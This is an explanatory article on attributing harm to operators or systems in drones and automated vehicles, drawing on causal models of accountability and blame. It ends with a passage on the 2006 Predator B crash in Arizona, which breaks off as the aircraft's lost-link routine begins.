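# Accountability for robots, drones and automated vehicles: why operator fault and system fault are hard to separate

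## The question and the terms it needs

Accountability for robots, drones and automated vehicles concerns how people find out why one of these machines did harm, and who must answer for it. These machines act partly on a person's commands and partly on their own software. So when a drone flies somewhere it should not, or a partly automated car hits someone, investigators have to ask whether the person, the machine or both failed. This is often hard to determine, for reasons that differ from one accident to the next.

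### A broken vase

*Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner, 2016) illustrates the problem with a vase in the middle of an otherwise empty room. The owner starts a robot vacuum cleaner, leaves for an hour and returns to find the vase in pieces. The example raises separate questions: what caused the damage, who is responsible for it and who is liable.

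The robot is the obvious answer to the first question, but nobody saw the vase fall. A cat may have come in through an open window and knocked it over, or a light earthquake may have tipped it. Suppose the robot's log records only when its bumper touched something. The robot takes 30 seconds to cross the room and five to turn round, and the log shows two ordinary crossings followed by a bump 15 seconds into the third. The robot probably hit the vase, but it could have hit the cat, which then took fright and jumped into the vase. If the owner knows that no window was open, the robot becomes the likely cause. A log that also gave the robot's position every five seconds might have settled the question.

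When a robot breaks a vase, the question of responsibility is which person or organisation is responsible. If the instructions limited the robot to rooms without fragile objects, the owner misused it. If the maker meant it for rooms with vases, then perhaps the maker should have built in a way to detect them, and the next step is to find which module fell short and which supplier provided it. Kacianka and colleagues define the responsible party as whoever started the chain of events that ended in the breakage. That seems too broad to be useful, since the person who presses the start button begins nearly every such chain. Two of the three, Kacianka and Pretschner, later narrowed the definition in *Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), which counts a person or company as responsible for a component only if they know about it and could do something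 about it.

Liability is the legal duty to pay or be punished, and it can fall on someone who was not at fault. Under a British act of 2018, for instance, the insurer must pay for damage that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself, even though the insurer did not control the car. *Remote Driving* (2022), an issues paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, lists that act among its starting points.

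Engineers in this field mostly use "accountability" to mean something different from all of these. An arrangement is accountable if it lets someone find out why an event happened and who must answer for it. A robot with a good log is more accountable than one without, regardless of who was at fault. Kacianka and colleagues accept that "We do not know" may sometimes be the best answer available, even with a good arrangement.

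### From intention to movement

The vacuum cleaner is a cyber-physical system, one in which software senses and acts on the physical world. Drones, automated cars and industrial control systems are others. Kacianka and Pretschner give two reasons why accountability matters so much for these systems. First, nobody can undo their physical actions. Second, they work alongside other systems that their builders did not know about in advance, which produces unplanned interactions.

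In a small drone, several components lie between what the pilot wants and what the aircraft does. When the pilot moves a control to go left, the remote control sends a radio command to the drone's receiver. The receiver passes it to the flight controller, the onboard computer, which calculates new engine speeds. The flight controller also receives data from a satellite positioning receiver and an inertial unit, which senses the aircraft's motion and orientation. A telemetry or video link shows the pilot where the drone is. If no command arrives, the flight controller of a typical four-rotor drone keeps it hovering in place.

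In this chain, which Kacianka and colleagues use as their main technical example, the pilot chose "left" and the software set the engine speeds. A fault can enter at any link. The return flow makes investigation harder, because even a careful pilot who steers by the drone's reported position will give a bad command if the report is wrong. In the log, the trouble would then appear to start with a human command.

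### Where the person comes in

The operator is the person who commands, supervises or advises the machine during use. The operating company is a company that runs a fleet of these machines. The drone pilot has direct control and commands each movement as it happens. Much of the difficulty in separating operator fault from system fault comes from the other arrangements, in which the operator does less.

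One of these is supervision. Driver assistance steers a car or controls its speed while a person must supervise and remains the driver. UNECE (2024), the UN body that writes vehicle regulations, describes its own category of assistance systems as supporting drivers without replacing them. An automated driving system performs the whole driving task, within set conditions, without a supervising driver. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary of the engineering society SAE International, uses that term only for levels 3 to 5 of its scale; UNECE puts its assistance systems at level 2. Two cars that look much the same can belong to different categories, because the distinction depends on what the person inside has to do.

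Some roles are hard to classify. Under the California Department of Motor Vehicles' 2026 rules, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a test driver must watch the road, supervise the automated driving system and be able to take over immediately, yet the car still counts as an autonomous test vehicle. The Law Commission describes another in-between role, the "user-in-charge", who sits within reach of the controls and is not responsible for the driving while the system is engaged, but must be fit and qualified to drive in case the system hands the task back.

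The person may also be somewhere else. Remote driving means steering, braking or accelerating a vehicle from a distance in real time. Remote assistance means giving information or advice from a distance to a vehicle that continues to drive itself. Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), a trade magazine, gives the example of a car that has to pass something. A remote person can drive it past, or can send instructions and let the car do the driving. Assistance can be as little as a one-word reply. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary notice from the US accident investigation board, describes one such case, in which a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, sent a remote worker a query about a school bus.

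This distinction is clear for someone holding a steering wheel but less clear for someone who only watches. In March 2022 the British standards body's vocabulary defined remote driving as performing the driving task in real time. The next edition, BSI (2023), extended the term to any one of steering, braking, releasing a brake or accelerating, and also to monitoring the road with a view to immediate, safety-critical intervention. The Law Commission takes the same view. The California DMV, however, lists among the tasks of a remote *assistant* alerting the automated driving system that it needs to bring the car to a safe stop. A worker who watches a video feed with a finger near a stop button could therefore be a driver under the British wording and an adviser under the Californian one, which matters a good deal if the worker looks away at the wrong moment.

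Finally, a person may only set goals beforehand. The California DMV excludes trip scheduling and the choice of destinations from the driving task, and a passenger who types in an address does not operate the car. But goals are not always fixed before the trip, since remote assistants may send a car revised ones during it.

All these arrangements can occur in a single journey, so investigators need to know the mode, which is the setting that determines which functions the machine performs and which the person performs at a given moment. Bogdoll et al. (2021), a survey of remote operation, notes that a car running at level 4 stays at that level while a remote assistant helps it but drops to level 1 or 2 if a remote driver has to step in. The trade magazine would class a car that depends on remote driving as level 3, so the level numbers are less settled than the distinction between remote assistance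 and remote driving. Official modes do not always cover every possibility. California's "autonomous mode" requires the automated driving system to be doing the driving, and its "conventional mode" requires a driver physically in the driver's seat, so read literally, neither covers a car that a remote driver is steering.

An override is a human input that replaces all or part of what the automation is doing. Partial overrides are troublesome because neither the person nor the machine is driving alone. For example, a driver who presses the accelerator while the car keeps steering has overridden only the speed control. Bredereke (2004) calls such arrangements shared-control systems, in which the user and the automation control the machine interdependently, and uses a robotic wheelchair to study the confusions they cause.

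### Is the operator part of the system?

The meaning of "system fault" depends on what the system includes, and safety engineers have long disagreed about whether it includes the operator. NIST, the US standards institute, gives two definitions in its glossary entry for *cyber-physical systems*. One lists human components alongside digital, analog and physical ones, so a tired operator is a faulty part and operator fault is a kind of system fault. The other mentions only computation and physical processes, so it is not a system fault when a person misreads a machine that is working to specification.

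The choice of system boundary affects how engineers build things as well as how they assign faults. In *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, Alexander, Herbert and Kelly warn against treating the operator as the answer to every hazard. Analysts can easily do this when they place the operator outside the system, because they can then assume that the operator will step in. As a stopgap, the paper draws the boundary around the machine, its controls and one responsible operator. From the outside, this combination looks like an ordinary crewed vehicle, so engineers can hold it to the same top-level requirements. It also suits laws written on the assumption that someone is in charge. But Alexander, Herbert and Kelly admit that it leads towards "one operator, one site of blame". They would prefer to model both people and machines as parts with roles, capabilities and constraints, an approach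 they take from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. This replaces the one large question about the human with many small ones. When they wrote, they could not point to a textbook that taught beginners how to do it.

The most useful way to classify faults after an accident is probably to separate the operator from everything the designers made. A system fault is a failure of the machine, its software, its interface or its design to do what it should have done. An operator fault is a failure by the operator to do what the role required and allowed. Under these definitions, a misleading display is a system fault, even though a person makes the resulting mistake. So is a design that requires more attention than a human can sustain.

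### What an attribution needs

To attribute harm to operator fault or system fault, an investigator needs a record of who or what acted, a counterfactual (what would have happened otherwise), a standard for what each party should have done, and some assurance that each party had a fair chance to meet that standard.

The record has to separate the person's inputs from the software's and show which mode was active at the time. Kacianka and colleagues ask that it be sound (everything in it really happened), complete (nothing that should be there is missing) and tamper-proof (nobody can alter it afterwards). The vacuum cleaner's bumper log may well be sound, but it is far from complete.

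The usual counterfactual is the but-for test, which counts something as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Formal causal models exist partly because this test gives the wrong answer in some cases, but its more common weakness is that it counts too many things as causes. The vase would still be whole if the owner had moved it, or if the maker had fitted a working vase detector. Both omissions count as causes, and the test gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

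Only a standard can do that. For the vase, it might be a line in the manual about fragile objects. For automated cars, a draft UN regulation would require the system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the countries concerned on 30 July 2026, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. Stating such a standard is easier than saying what a competent and careful driver would have done in a particular half-second. The usual standard for the person, "supervise the system", is even vaguer.

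A standard is also unfair if nobody could have met it. Alexander and colleagues point to the control rooms of nuclear and chemical plants, where operators struggle to stay vigilant through long quiet periods and then have to intervene suddenly, without the understanding or practice they need. They expect the supervisors of uncrewed aircraft to have the same trouble. Kacianka and Pretschner analyze a simplified version of the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. They first assume that the safety driver could always have braked in time, which makes both the driver and Uber accountable for some part of the car. They then drop that assumption, because people asked to watch an uneventful system for hours will lose focus, and under one of their three definitions of accountability the driver is no longer accountable. They wrote before the official investigation had finished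 and filled the gaps with guesses, so their analysis is not evidence about the actual driver, but it does show that an assumption about human attention can change who is accountable.

If people skip this last requirement, the operator may become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Some philosophers see a responsibility gap when people apply the requirement strictly and nobody meets it, because a machine has done harm and no person can fairly answer for it.

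Which of the four fails varies from case to case. A stray drone's log may have too little detail to show whose command took it off course. A car may record every press of the pedal, but the record may not show what the car would have done if the driver hadn't pressed it. When a remote worker gives a car the wrong answer, there may be no doubt about what the worker did, and the argument is over how far the car should have relied on that answer.

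## A drone enters restricted airspace: finding the cause from logs

The main technical example in Kacianka and colleagues is a small drone that enters closed airspace near an airport or a military site. The pilot may have steered it there, an attacker may have taken over the controls, or something on board, such as the position sensor, may have failed. The flight and its logs are invented, which makes the case easier than one with logs from a real flight, but the logs still leave much about the cause uncertain.

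### Two logs that differ in one entry

Kacianka and colleagues first sketch a detailed log. At timestamp 600 the pilot thinks "I want to go left", at 601 the remote control sends the command, and a few entries later the flight controller cuts the left engine from 5 volts to 2.5 while the other engines stay at 5. The pilot's thoughts are in the log only because an investigator added them. No device can record an intention, so someone has to infer it from other witnesses or ask the pilot, who may lie.

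They then condense the flight into two short logs, like those a program might produce after someone finds the drone in the closed zone, which is to the left.

| Step | Source | Repeated-command log | Single-command log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote control | Take-off command | Take-off command |
| 2 | Drone | All engines at full throttle | All engines at full throttle |
| 3 | Drone | No commands; hover | No commands; hover |
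| 4 | Remote control | "Go left" command | "Go left" command |
| 5 | Drone | Speed up left engine, keep others stable | Speed up left engine, keep others stable |
| 6 | Remote control | "Go left" command | No command |
| 7 | Drone | Already going left, keep going left | Already going left, keep going left |

In both logs, steps 6 and 7 then repeat until the drone is in the zone. The logs differ only at step 6, which comes from the remote control, so an investigator who had only the drone's entries could not tell the two flights apart.

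Condensing a log can also introduce mistakes. In the short logs, the drone goes left by speeding up its left engine, but in the detailed log that engine slows down, which is how a four-rotor drone tilts left. Someone who read only the short version might look for an engine fault that never happened.

### From a log to a cause

A log lists events, but working out which event caused which takes further knowledge. Kacianka and colleagues put what they know about the drone into a system model, including the rule that it hovers when no command arrives. Their world model covers gravity, motion and weather, and perhaps the coordinates of restricted airspace. They use the term "background" for everything that nobody knew or considered.

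They draw a causal graph from these. Every fact in the log becomes a node. A solid arrow joins two nodes if the log shows one event led to the other, and a dashed arrow joins them if the system model or world model implies that it should have. The investigator then follows the arrows back to where they start.

If the log shows repeated commands, the cause traces back to the pilot, because without those commands the drone would have hovered and not entered the zone. If the log shows a single command, the drone should have stopped and hovered afterwards, and the investigator has to find out why it kept going. Kacianka and colleagues would check the remote control first, then the drone's parts, and finally whether an attacker had injected commands.

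The paper is inconsistent about whether the pilot is to blame. The caption to the single-command graph describes the pilot as "not to blame" and places the fault with the drone, but the text calls the pilot "at least partly to blame" because the pilot started the drone. The text seems to treat any cause as grounds for blame. Take-off was a cause, since a drone on the ground cannot stray, but it is also a cause of flights where nothing goes wrong. The caption makes more sense, although it assumes that a pilot may take off and go left for a moment, and may then expect the drone to hover. Neither the graph nor the log contains that assumption.

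The repeated-command log is also less conclusive than it looks. Its caption describes the pilot as steering into the zone "deliberately", but the log records only commands, not the reasons for them. A pilot misled by a wrong position report or acting under threat would send the same commands. Kacianka's (2022) doctoral dissertation, *Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems*, covers more of these possibilities by merging four models of a drone that enters a no-fly zone. One has the drone under either human or autopilot control. The others add attacks (blackmailing the pilot, faking the satellite signal, hacking the database), failures of satellite positioning, and ways to lose control, such as a broken radio link or pilot error. Kacianka acknowledges that merging the models still requires experts and that the chapter offers well-founded intuitions but no proof that the approach works.

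### The but-for test with numbers

In 2016 Kacianka and colleagues followed the arrows by eye. They had not yet worked out how to extract causes from such a graph automatically, but they meant to use the formal theory of the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. It rests on the structural causal model, which Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020), in *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models*, define as a triple

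$$M = (\mathcal{U}, \mathcal{V}, \mathcal{F}).$$

The exogenous variables $\mathcal{U}$ get their values from outside the model. For each endogenous variable in $\mathcal{V}$, $\mathcal{F}$ contains a function that calculates its value from the values of the other variables. To work out what would have happened if one endogenous variable had been different, the investigator replaces its function with a fixed value, leaves the other functions unchanged and recalculates.

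The following numbers are an illustration, although the speed matches the one in the detailed log. A drone is moving left at 5 m/s and is 20 m from the boundary when the pilot releases the stick. The controller should brake at 2.5 m/s², which would stop the drone in

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{5^2}{2 \times 2.5} = 5 \text{ m}.$$

The drone does not brake, and it crosses the boundary 4 seconds later. The pilot could prevent this by steering the other way. If that slows the drone at the same rate as braking, the pilot has only 3 seconds to start, because the drone needs the last 5 m to stop.

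Let $L$ mean that the pilot gave the command to go left, $B$ that the controller braked, $C$ that the pilot counter-steered in time, and $E$ that the drone entered the zone. Then

$$E = L \land \lnot B \land \lnot C.$$

The drone enters restricted airspace if the pilot sends it left, the controller fails to brake and the pilot fails to counter-steer, and all three happened. The drone would have stayed out if any one of them had not happened, so each passes the but-for test. Two of these causes belong to the pilot and one to the machine. Take-off would also count as a cause if the model included it.

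The calculation is correct, but it doesn't separate operator fault from system fault. Going left 20 m from the boundary may be ordinary flying. Whether the pilot should have counter-steered depends on how soon a person could notice that the drone wasn't slowing down as it should, and on whether anyone had told the pilot this could happen, neither of which is in the equation.

Suppose instead that the pilot releases the stick only 4 m from the boundary. A working controller would still need 5 m to stop the drone, so the drone would cross the line at about 2.2 m/s and stop 1 m inside. The pilot could not have kept it out by counter-steering at the same rate either. The controller is still broken in this case, but its failure is no longer a cause of the entry. An investigator who found the fault and looked no further would wrongly blame it for the entry.

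The answer also depends on whether the investigator wants to explain why the drone entered the zone or why it got so far. A working drone would also have entered, but it would have stopped after the first metre. If this one flew 200 m into the zone, the missing braking caused the extra distance.

### When the but-for test fails

The but-for test works poorly when two things are each enough to produce the harm. Suppose the pilot holds the stick to the left all the way into the zone, while a fault has also left the controller stuck on "left". The drone would have entered even if the pilot had let go, because of the stuck controller, and even if the controller had worked, because of the pilot's steering. Neither passes the test when considered separately, so neither counts as a cause of the entry.

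Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause deals with this. Halpern published the current version in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). In a model $M$ with background values $u$, the event $X = x$, which may involve several variables at once, is an actual cause of the outcome $\varphi$ if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: Both happened, or $(M,u) \models (X = x) \land \varphi$.
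- AC2: There is a set of variables $W$, with actual values $w$, and an alternative value $x'$ such that $(M,u) \models [X \leftarrow x', W \leftarrow w]\,\lnot\varphi$.
- AC3: $X$ is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

AC2, the main condition, is that the outcome would have been different if $X$ had been different. In testing this, the investigator may hold a set of other variables, $W$, at the values they actually had. If $W$ is empty, AC2 is the but-for test.

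In the double-"left" case, changing both the pilot's command and the controller's state keeps the drone out, but changing only one does not. The actual cause is therefore the pair, and the pilot's command is only part of it. Halpern acknowledges that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of one under this version of the definition, which is stricter than the two before it.

Holding variables fixed matters most when a pilot overrides the autopilot. Suppose a planned route leads into the zone, but the pilot takes manual control and steers left into it before the autopilot would have entered. Under the but-for test, the pilot's command is not a cause, because the autopilot would have flown the drone in anyway. AC2 lets the investigator hold fixed that the autopilot was not in control and ask what would have happened if the pilot had not steered left. The drone would have stayed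 out, so the pilot's command is an actual cause and the planned route is not. In the standard textbook version, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone hits first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

The result depends on including a variable for whether the autopilot was in control. If the modeller leaves it out, the pilot's command and the planned route together become the cause, as in the double-"left" case. The same problem arises if the log does not record this information, and causal theory cannot recover it afterwards.

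The cause identified can also depend on what the model treats as normal. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, refines the definition to take account of normality, since people are more inclined to call an unusual event a cause. Kacianka points out that this would be easy to abuse, because a brake failure will never show up as the cause of an accident if the model treats brake failure as normal. Halpern writes that the best anyone can do is show that a definition of cause is useful, and he doesn't claim to have found the one right definition.

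### Degrees of responsibility

An event either is an actual cause or is not. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, introduced a degree of responsibility to make finer distinctions. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, use a simple form of it:

$$\text{responsibility of } v = \frac{1}{k},$$

where $k$ is the number of variables in the smallest actual cause that contains $v$. If no actual cause contains it, its responsibility is 0. Chockler and Halpern's example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, one switched vote would change the result, so each of the six supporters has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, six people would have to switch, and each supporter has responsibility 1/6.

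"Responsibility" here measures how many things would have to change to avoid the outcome. For the drone with 20 m to spare, the command, the missing braking and the missing counter-steer each have responsibility 1. These values add up to 3, so they are not shares of a total. When the pilot and the stuck controller both send the drone left, each has responsibility 1/2. That does not mean each is half at fault, because the figure would be the same whether the pilot had ignored a warning or was obeying air traffic control. Another name for this measure would probably cause less confusion.

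Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame comes closer to what people usually mean, because it includes what someone knew. It is the expected degree of responsibility over the situations that the person thought possible:

$$\text{blame} = \sum_i p_i \times \text{responsibility in situation } i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the person gave to situation $i$. Take a pilot who believes the drone fails to brake on one flight in a hundred, and who knows that counter-steering would come too late. In 99 cases the drone stays out and the pilot has no responsibility for an entry. In the remaining case the responsibility is 1, so the blame for going left is 0.01. For a pilot who has seen this drone fail to brake on one flight in four, it is 0.25. The drone is equally broken in both cases. This is an improvement, but a pilot who never read the safety notice would also get a low score, and most people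 would want to ask whether the pilot ought to have read it. (Information theory offers another way to measure a person's contribution.)

### What a person had undertaken to do

Kacianka's dissertation adds the missing standard. It defines a person or organisation as responsible for an outcome if their action was a cause of it, they had a commitment about how to act, and they could choose freely. A commitment is a set of permitted actions, which may come from a contract, a law or a general expectation. Where there isn't one, the standard is what a normal, law-abiding person would have done. People are to blame if they broke the commitment and keeping it would have prevented the harm.

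A river pollution example, which Kacianka adapts from Halpern, shows the difference between causing harm and being to blame for it. Fish die if two companies together dump more than 120 kg of pollutant. Company A has a permit for 100 kg and dumps 100. Company B has no permit and dumps 60. Either company could have saved the fish by dumping nothing, so both are causes, but only B is to blame because A kept to its permit. If the fish can survive only 80 kg, A's 100 kg kills them even when B dumps nothing. Both companies have then kept their commitments, so nobody is to blame. Kacianka regards this as a flaw that the system's designers should have caught beforehand.

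Applied to the drone, the definition supports the caption rather than the text. If the only rule is to release the stick at least 10 m from the boundary, a pilot who released it at 20 m followed the rule and is not to blame. A pilot acting under blackmail does not meet the requirement of free choice. The controller cannot be responsible, because Kacianka limits responsibility to people and organisations, so the question is whether whoever undertook to supply a drone that hovers is responsible. The difficulty is then in writing down the commitments. A commitment by the pilot to counter-steer would have to specify how quickly the pilot must notice a failure they had no reason to expect.

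Responsibility still leaves open who has to answer to whom, and here definitions of accountability differ. Kacianka and Pretschner compared three of them in Z, a mathematical notation for specifying software:

- Under a definition from psychology by Hall and colleagues, it is enough that someone might evaluate what a component did. In practice almost any log will do.
- Under a definition by the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, an agent must explain its decisions to a principal, who can punish a failure to explain. Machines feel no punishment, so Kacianka and Pretschner require instead that the principal built the component or can correct it.
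- RACI, a management scheme, divides people into those who are responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. Kacianka and Pretschner adapt it so that the accountable party is the one who knew about the component that caused the event and could have corrected it.

In the simplified car crash, Hall's definition picks out the chassis and the driving software. Lindberg's links the chassis to the safety driver and the software to Uber, while RACI picks out only Uber. The same facts can therefore give different answers depending on the definition, which somebody should have chosen before the accident.

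In 2020 Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner expressed Lindberg's definition of accountability and RACI as patterns in a causal graph. In one of their drone examples, a hobby pilot takes off in bad weather without permission and crashes. This fits Lindberg's pattern, with the pilot as the agent. In a military version, a commander consults meteorologists and then orders the pilot to take off. Under RACI the pilot is still responsible for the loss, but the commander is accountable.

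They also use the graphs to decide what a drone needs to record. Suppose an attacker can influence both the pilot and the drone. The attacker may then cause both the pilot's commands and the drone's movements, so an investigator can't tell from those two records alone how much the pilot contributed. The designers could add an intrusion detector and use its log as a proxy for the attacker's actions. Or they could make sure that the pilot can affect the drone only through the remote control and that the attacker can't tamper with the remote control. They could then measure the pilot's effect on the remote control and the remote control's effect on the drone separately, and combine the two to get the pilot's effect on the drone. This works for estimating effects over many flights, but an investigator still has to work out what happened on the particular flight when a drone strayed.

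In the dissertation, accountability includes a causal pattern, a duty to report and a power to punish. The dissertation also adds a definition by Mark Bovens, which has the same causal graph as Lindberg's but differs in the reporting and the punishment. Bovens allows punishment for what the agent did, whereas Lindberg requires only a power to punish the agent for not explaining it. A causal graph therefore cannot show which of the two definitions a system satisfies. Graphs are more useful for ruling people out. Kacianka argues that if no path leads from someone's actions to the harm, that person cannot be accountable for it under any definition. The graph has to be right for this to clear anyone.

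### Comparing each part with its specification

Engineers often have written standards for the parts of a machine, and a separate line of research uses them to assign blame. Its best-known authors are Gregor Gössler and Daniel Le Métayer. *Programs as Actual Causes* (2015) explains that this approach gives each component a contract stating how it should behave, and treats the component as a black box, so the investigator does not need to see inside it.

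*Program Actions as Actual Causes* (2015) sets out steps for finding the cause from logs. The investigator compares each component's part of the log with its specification and looks for the first departure. If there is none, the component is not faulty and the investigator rules it out. Otherwise, the investigator replaces everything from that departure onward with correct behaviour. If the harm would then not have happened, the faulty component was a necessary cause. The same test works for a group of faulty components.

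In the single-command log, the controller complies until step 7, when it keeps going left instead of hovering. If the rest of its record is replaced with braking and hovering, a drone with 20 m to spare stays out of the zone, so the controller is a necessary cause. The pilot has done nothing wrong under the 10 m rule, so take-off and the one "left" command are not considered as causes. This analysis reaches the same verdict as the caption and gives a reason for it.

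In the case with only 4 m to spare, the pilot broke the rule by releasing too late, and the controller failed to brake. Correcting only the controller still leaves the drone 1 m inside. If only the pilot's error is corrected, so that the release comes at 10 m, the broken controller still carries the drone in. Only correcting both keeps it out. Under the but-for test, the pilot's command was the sole cause because the flight was compared with one in which the pilot never went left. The comparison with specifications uses a flight in which the pilot went left but released in time, and it reveals both faults. This comparison is better for deciding who was at fault, since nobody had forbidden the pilot to go left.

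*Causality Analysis for Concurrent Reactive Systems (Extended Abstract)* (Dimitrova, 2019) also uses the observed record and the components' specifications. In that setting, the requirement on the whole system is looser than the specifications of its components, so a component can violate its specification while the system still meets its requirement. A drone that braked at 2 m/s² instead of 2.5 m/s² would need 6.25 m to stop, which breaches its specification, but with 20 m available it would still stay out of the restricted airspace.

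A quicker method is to look for the first wrong step. Arbab, of the Dutch research institute CWI, describes a crop-surveillance drone that fails to keep its altitude. The designer can see from the record that it tried to reach the far side of the field, ran out of energy and had to make an emergency landing. The component behind the first action that broke the requirement may be the route planner, and the designer can at least rule out the part that evades wildlife. Arbab offers this method to help designers. Using it to assign fault would be risky, because the first breach may not have affected the outcome. Arbab also notes that drones in a team can each act reasonably and still produce a bad result together.

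All these methods have trouble when one part reacts to another. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* reports that Gössler and colleagues' early version could miss causes because it did not fully capture how one component's behaviour affects the rest. Later versions also replace any part of the log that the fault may have affected. This is feasible for software with a specification. For a human pilot, it requires knowing how the pilot would have reacted if the drone had behaved properly, but the log only records how the pilot reacted when it misbehaved.

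People also lack a complete specification. A rule about releasing the stick at 10 m does not cover a pilot who sees another aircraft and has to choose between entering the closed zone and a collision. Robots and drones have a similar problem in unknown surroundings, where Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner consider it impractical to specify every permitted action. A controller that has learned its behaviour from data is even harder to specify. Its designers can state the task, such as reaching the end of a road without a crash, but usually have no list of the correct steering angle for every scene. After a crash, they know that the controller failed the task, but there may be no particular moment at which it first departed from a specification.

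### Explaining the crashes of a learned controller

Yaacov and colleagues partly get around this problem by treating the controller as a black box and changing the scene around it. In their test cases, a simulated car steered by a neural network hits an obstacle on a track full of them. They try to find the smallest set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track, and they call that set an explanation.

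Testing every combination of obstacles takes too many simulations, so testing starts with the obstacles that have the highest degree of responsibility. An earlier method could only remove obstacles and often produced ties. In one crash, removing any one of five obstacles would have prevented it, so all five had a responsibility of 1, although only three belonged to the explanation.

Yaacov and colleagues move the obstacles instead and measure how far they have to go. They replace $1/k$ with

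$$\frac{1}{1+d},$$

where $d$ is the size of the smallest change that involves the obstacle and prevents the crash. An obstacle that needs only a nudge scores close to 1. In practice they approximate this by trying random changes. With 200 of these, the five tied obstacles scored 0.90, 0.66, 0.55, 0.38 and 0.36, and the top three were the ones in the explanation.

They tested the method in two simulators, LiteRacer and MetaDrive, on 15 types of track with 100 crashes each and between 10 and 14 obstacles per scene. The distance-based ranking consistently needed fewer simulation runs than the older one to find an explanation, often far fewer. Some crashes have several explanations, so they also measured how early each ranking covered all of them, on a scale where higher is better. The older ranking scored between 0.08 and 0.41, and the distance-based one between 0.19 and 0.46. The distance-based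 ranking did better in 74 of the 75 combinations of track type and number of obstacles, and tied in the other.

This helps engineers learn what kind of scene makes a controller fail. But it ranks features of the scene, not the parties who might be at fault, so an obstacle's score of 0.90 doesn't show who was at fault. The model allows only obstacles as causes and has no variable for the controller. It therefore can't identify the controller, a supervisor, a manufacturer or whoever put the obstacles there as a cause.

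The idea is hard to extend to the drone, because the smallest change that would have kept it out of the zone is measured in different units for each party. The pilot might have needed to release the stick a few metres earlier or notice the failure a second sooner, while the maker might have needed to correct one line of software or test for another month. To compare these changes, someone would first have to decide how many metres of stick release equal a month of testing, and that decision would already determine how the parties rank.

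## The 2006 Predator B crash in Arizona: a fault in the remote cockpit

Early on 25 April 2006 a Predator B, an uncrewed aircraft with a wingspan of 66 feet, crashed in the Arizona desert near Nogales. It injured nobody, but it came down within 100 yards of a house. US Customs and Border Protection owned the aircraft and used it for border surveillance, while the manufacturer, General Atomics, flew and maintained it under contract. According to an NTSB press release (2007), this was the board's first investigation of an uncrewed aircraft accident.

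The Predator's recorded data show why its engine stopped and, almost to the second, when, whereas it was hard to work out from the invented drone's logs what took it off course. It is harder to say how far the pilot was at fault for skipping a checklist, and how far the designers were at fault for a control station in which skipping it could stop the engine.

### One lever, two functions

The pilot flew from a ground control station at an army airfield in Sierra Vista. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) describes two nearly identical consoles in the station. The pilot normally flew from the first, and a Border Patrol agent operated the aircraft's camera from the second. If the first console failed, the pilot could fly from the second. Each console had a "condition lever", whose function depended on whether the console was being used to fly the aircraft or operate the camera.

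| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console working the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Feathers the propeller (turns its blades edge-on to the wind) | Closes the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle position, which locked the camera's iris. If the second console then took over flying the aircraft, the same position would cut off the fuel without anyone touching the lever. A log would show a command from the pilot's console that the pilot had never chosen to give.

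The only protection was a checklist, which required the pilot to set the second console's levers to match those on the first before switching, with a pilot in each seat. But the agency's procedures gave the second pilot's role to the avionics technician, who looked after the station's electronics.

### From a frozen screen to a crash

The flight had started almost two hours late because a technician could not establish a radio link from the first console. The manufacturer's support staff had not seen the problem before. On their advice the technician swapped the main processor cards between the two consoles. Both consoles then worked, and the aircraft took off at 18:51.

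The accident pilot began a second shift at the controls at 03:00. Soon afterwards the lower screen on the first console went blank, then came back with frozen data. The pilot asked for the Border Patrol agent's seat, and the agent left the station. Before switching, the pilot checked that the second console's stability system was on and its ignition "hot". Those are the first two of the checklist's five items, and the third is the lever. The pilot had not consulted the checklist and later told investigators that they had been in a "hurry".

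Control passed to the second console at 03:32:57. The data show the lever in the stop position one second later, and an engine-out warning on a lower display three seconds after that. The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why, and told the technician that the second console had frozen too, although it was working.

The crew then cut the radio link on purpose, expecting the aircraft to climb and fly a preset course on its own until they could regain contact. The pilot described this as the pilot's own decision, while the technician remembered proposing it. Nobody recorded conversations in the station, so investigators could not check the two accounts against a recording. All telemetry stopped at 03:35:03, presumably when the technician switched off the ground terminal that carried the link.

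The pilot had also phoned an instructor in a hangar across the ramp. The instructor arrived shortly after the crew cut the link and saw that the controls were in the wrong positions. By then the aircraft was too low for the station's direct radio link to reach it. It hit rising ground at about 03:50, some 17 minutes after the engine stopped.

### Flying without a link

When a Predator lost its link, it normally turned to a preset heading, went to full power and climbed for 51 seconds. It then flew to a series of preset points until someone restored contact. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to the border agency confirms that the aircraft began this routine, but without engine power it could not climb.

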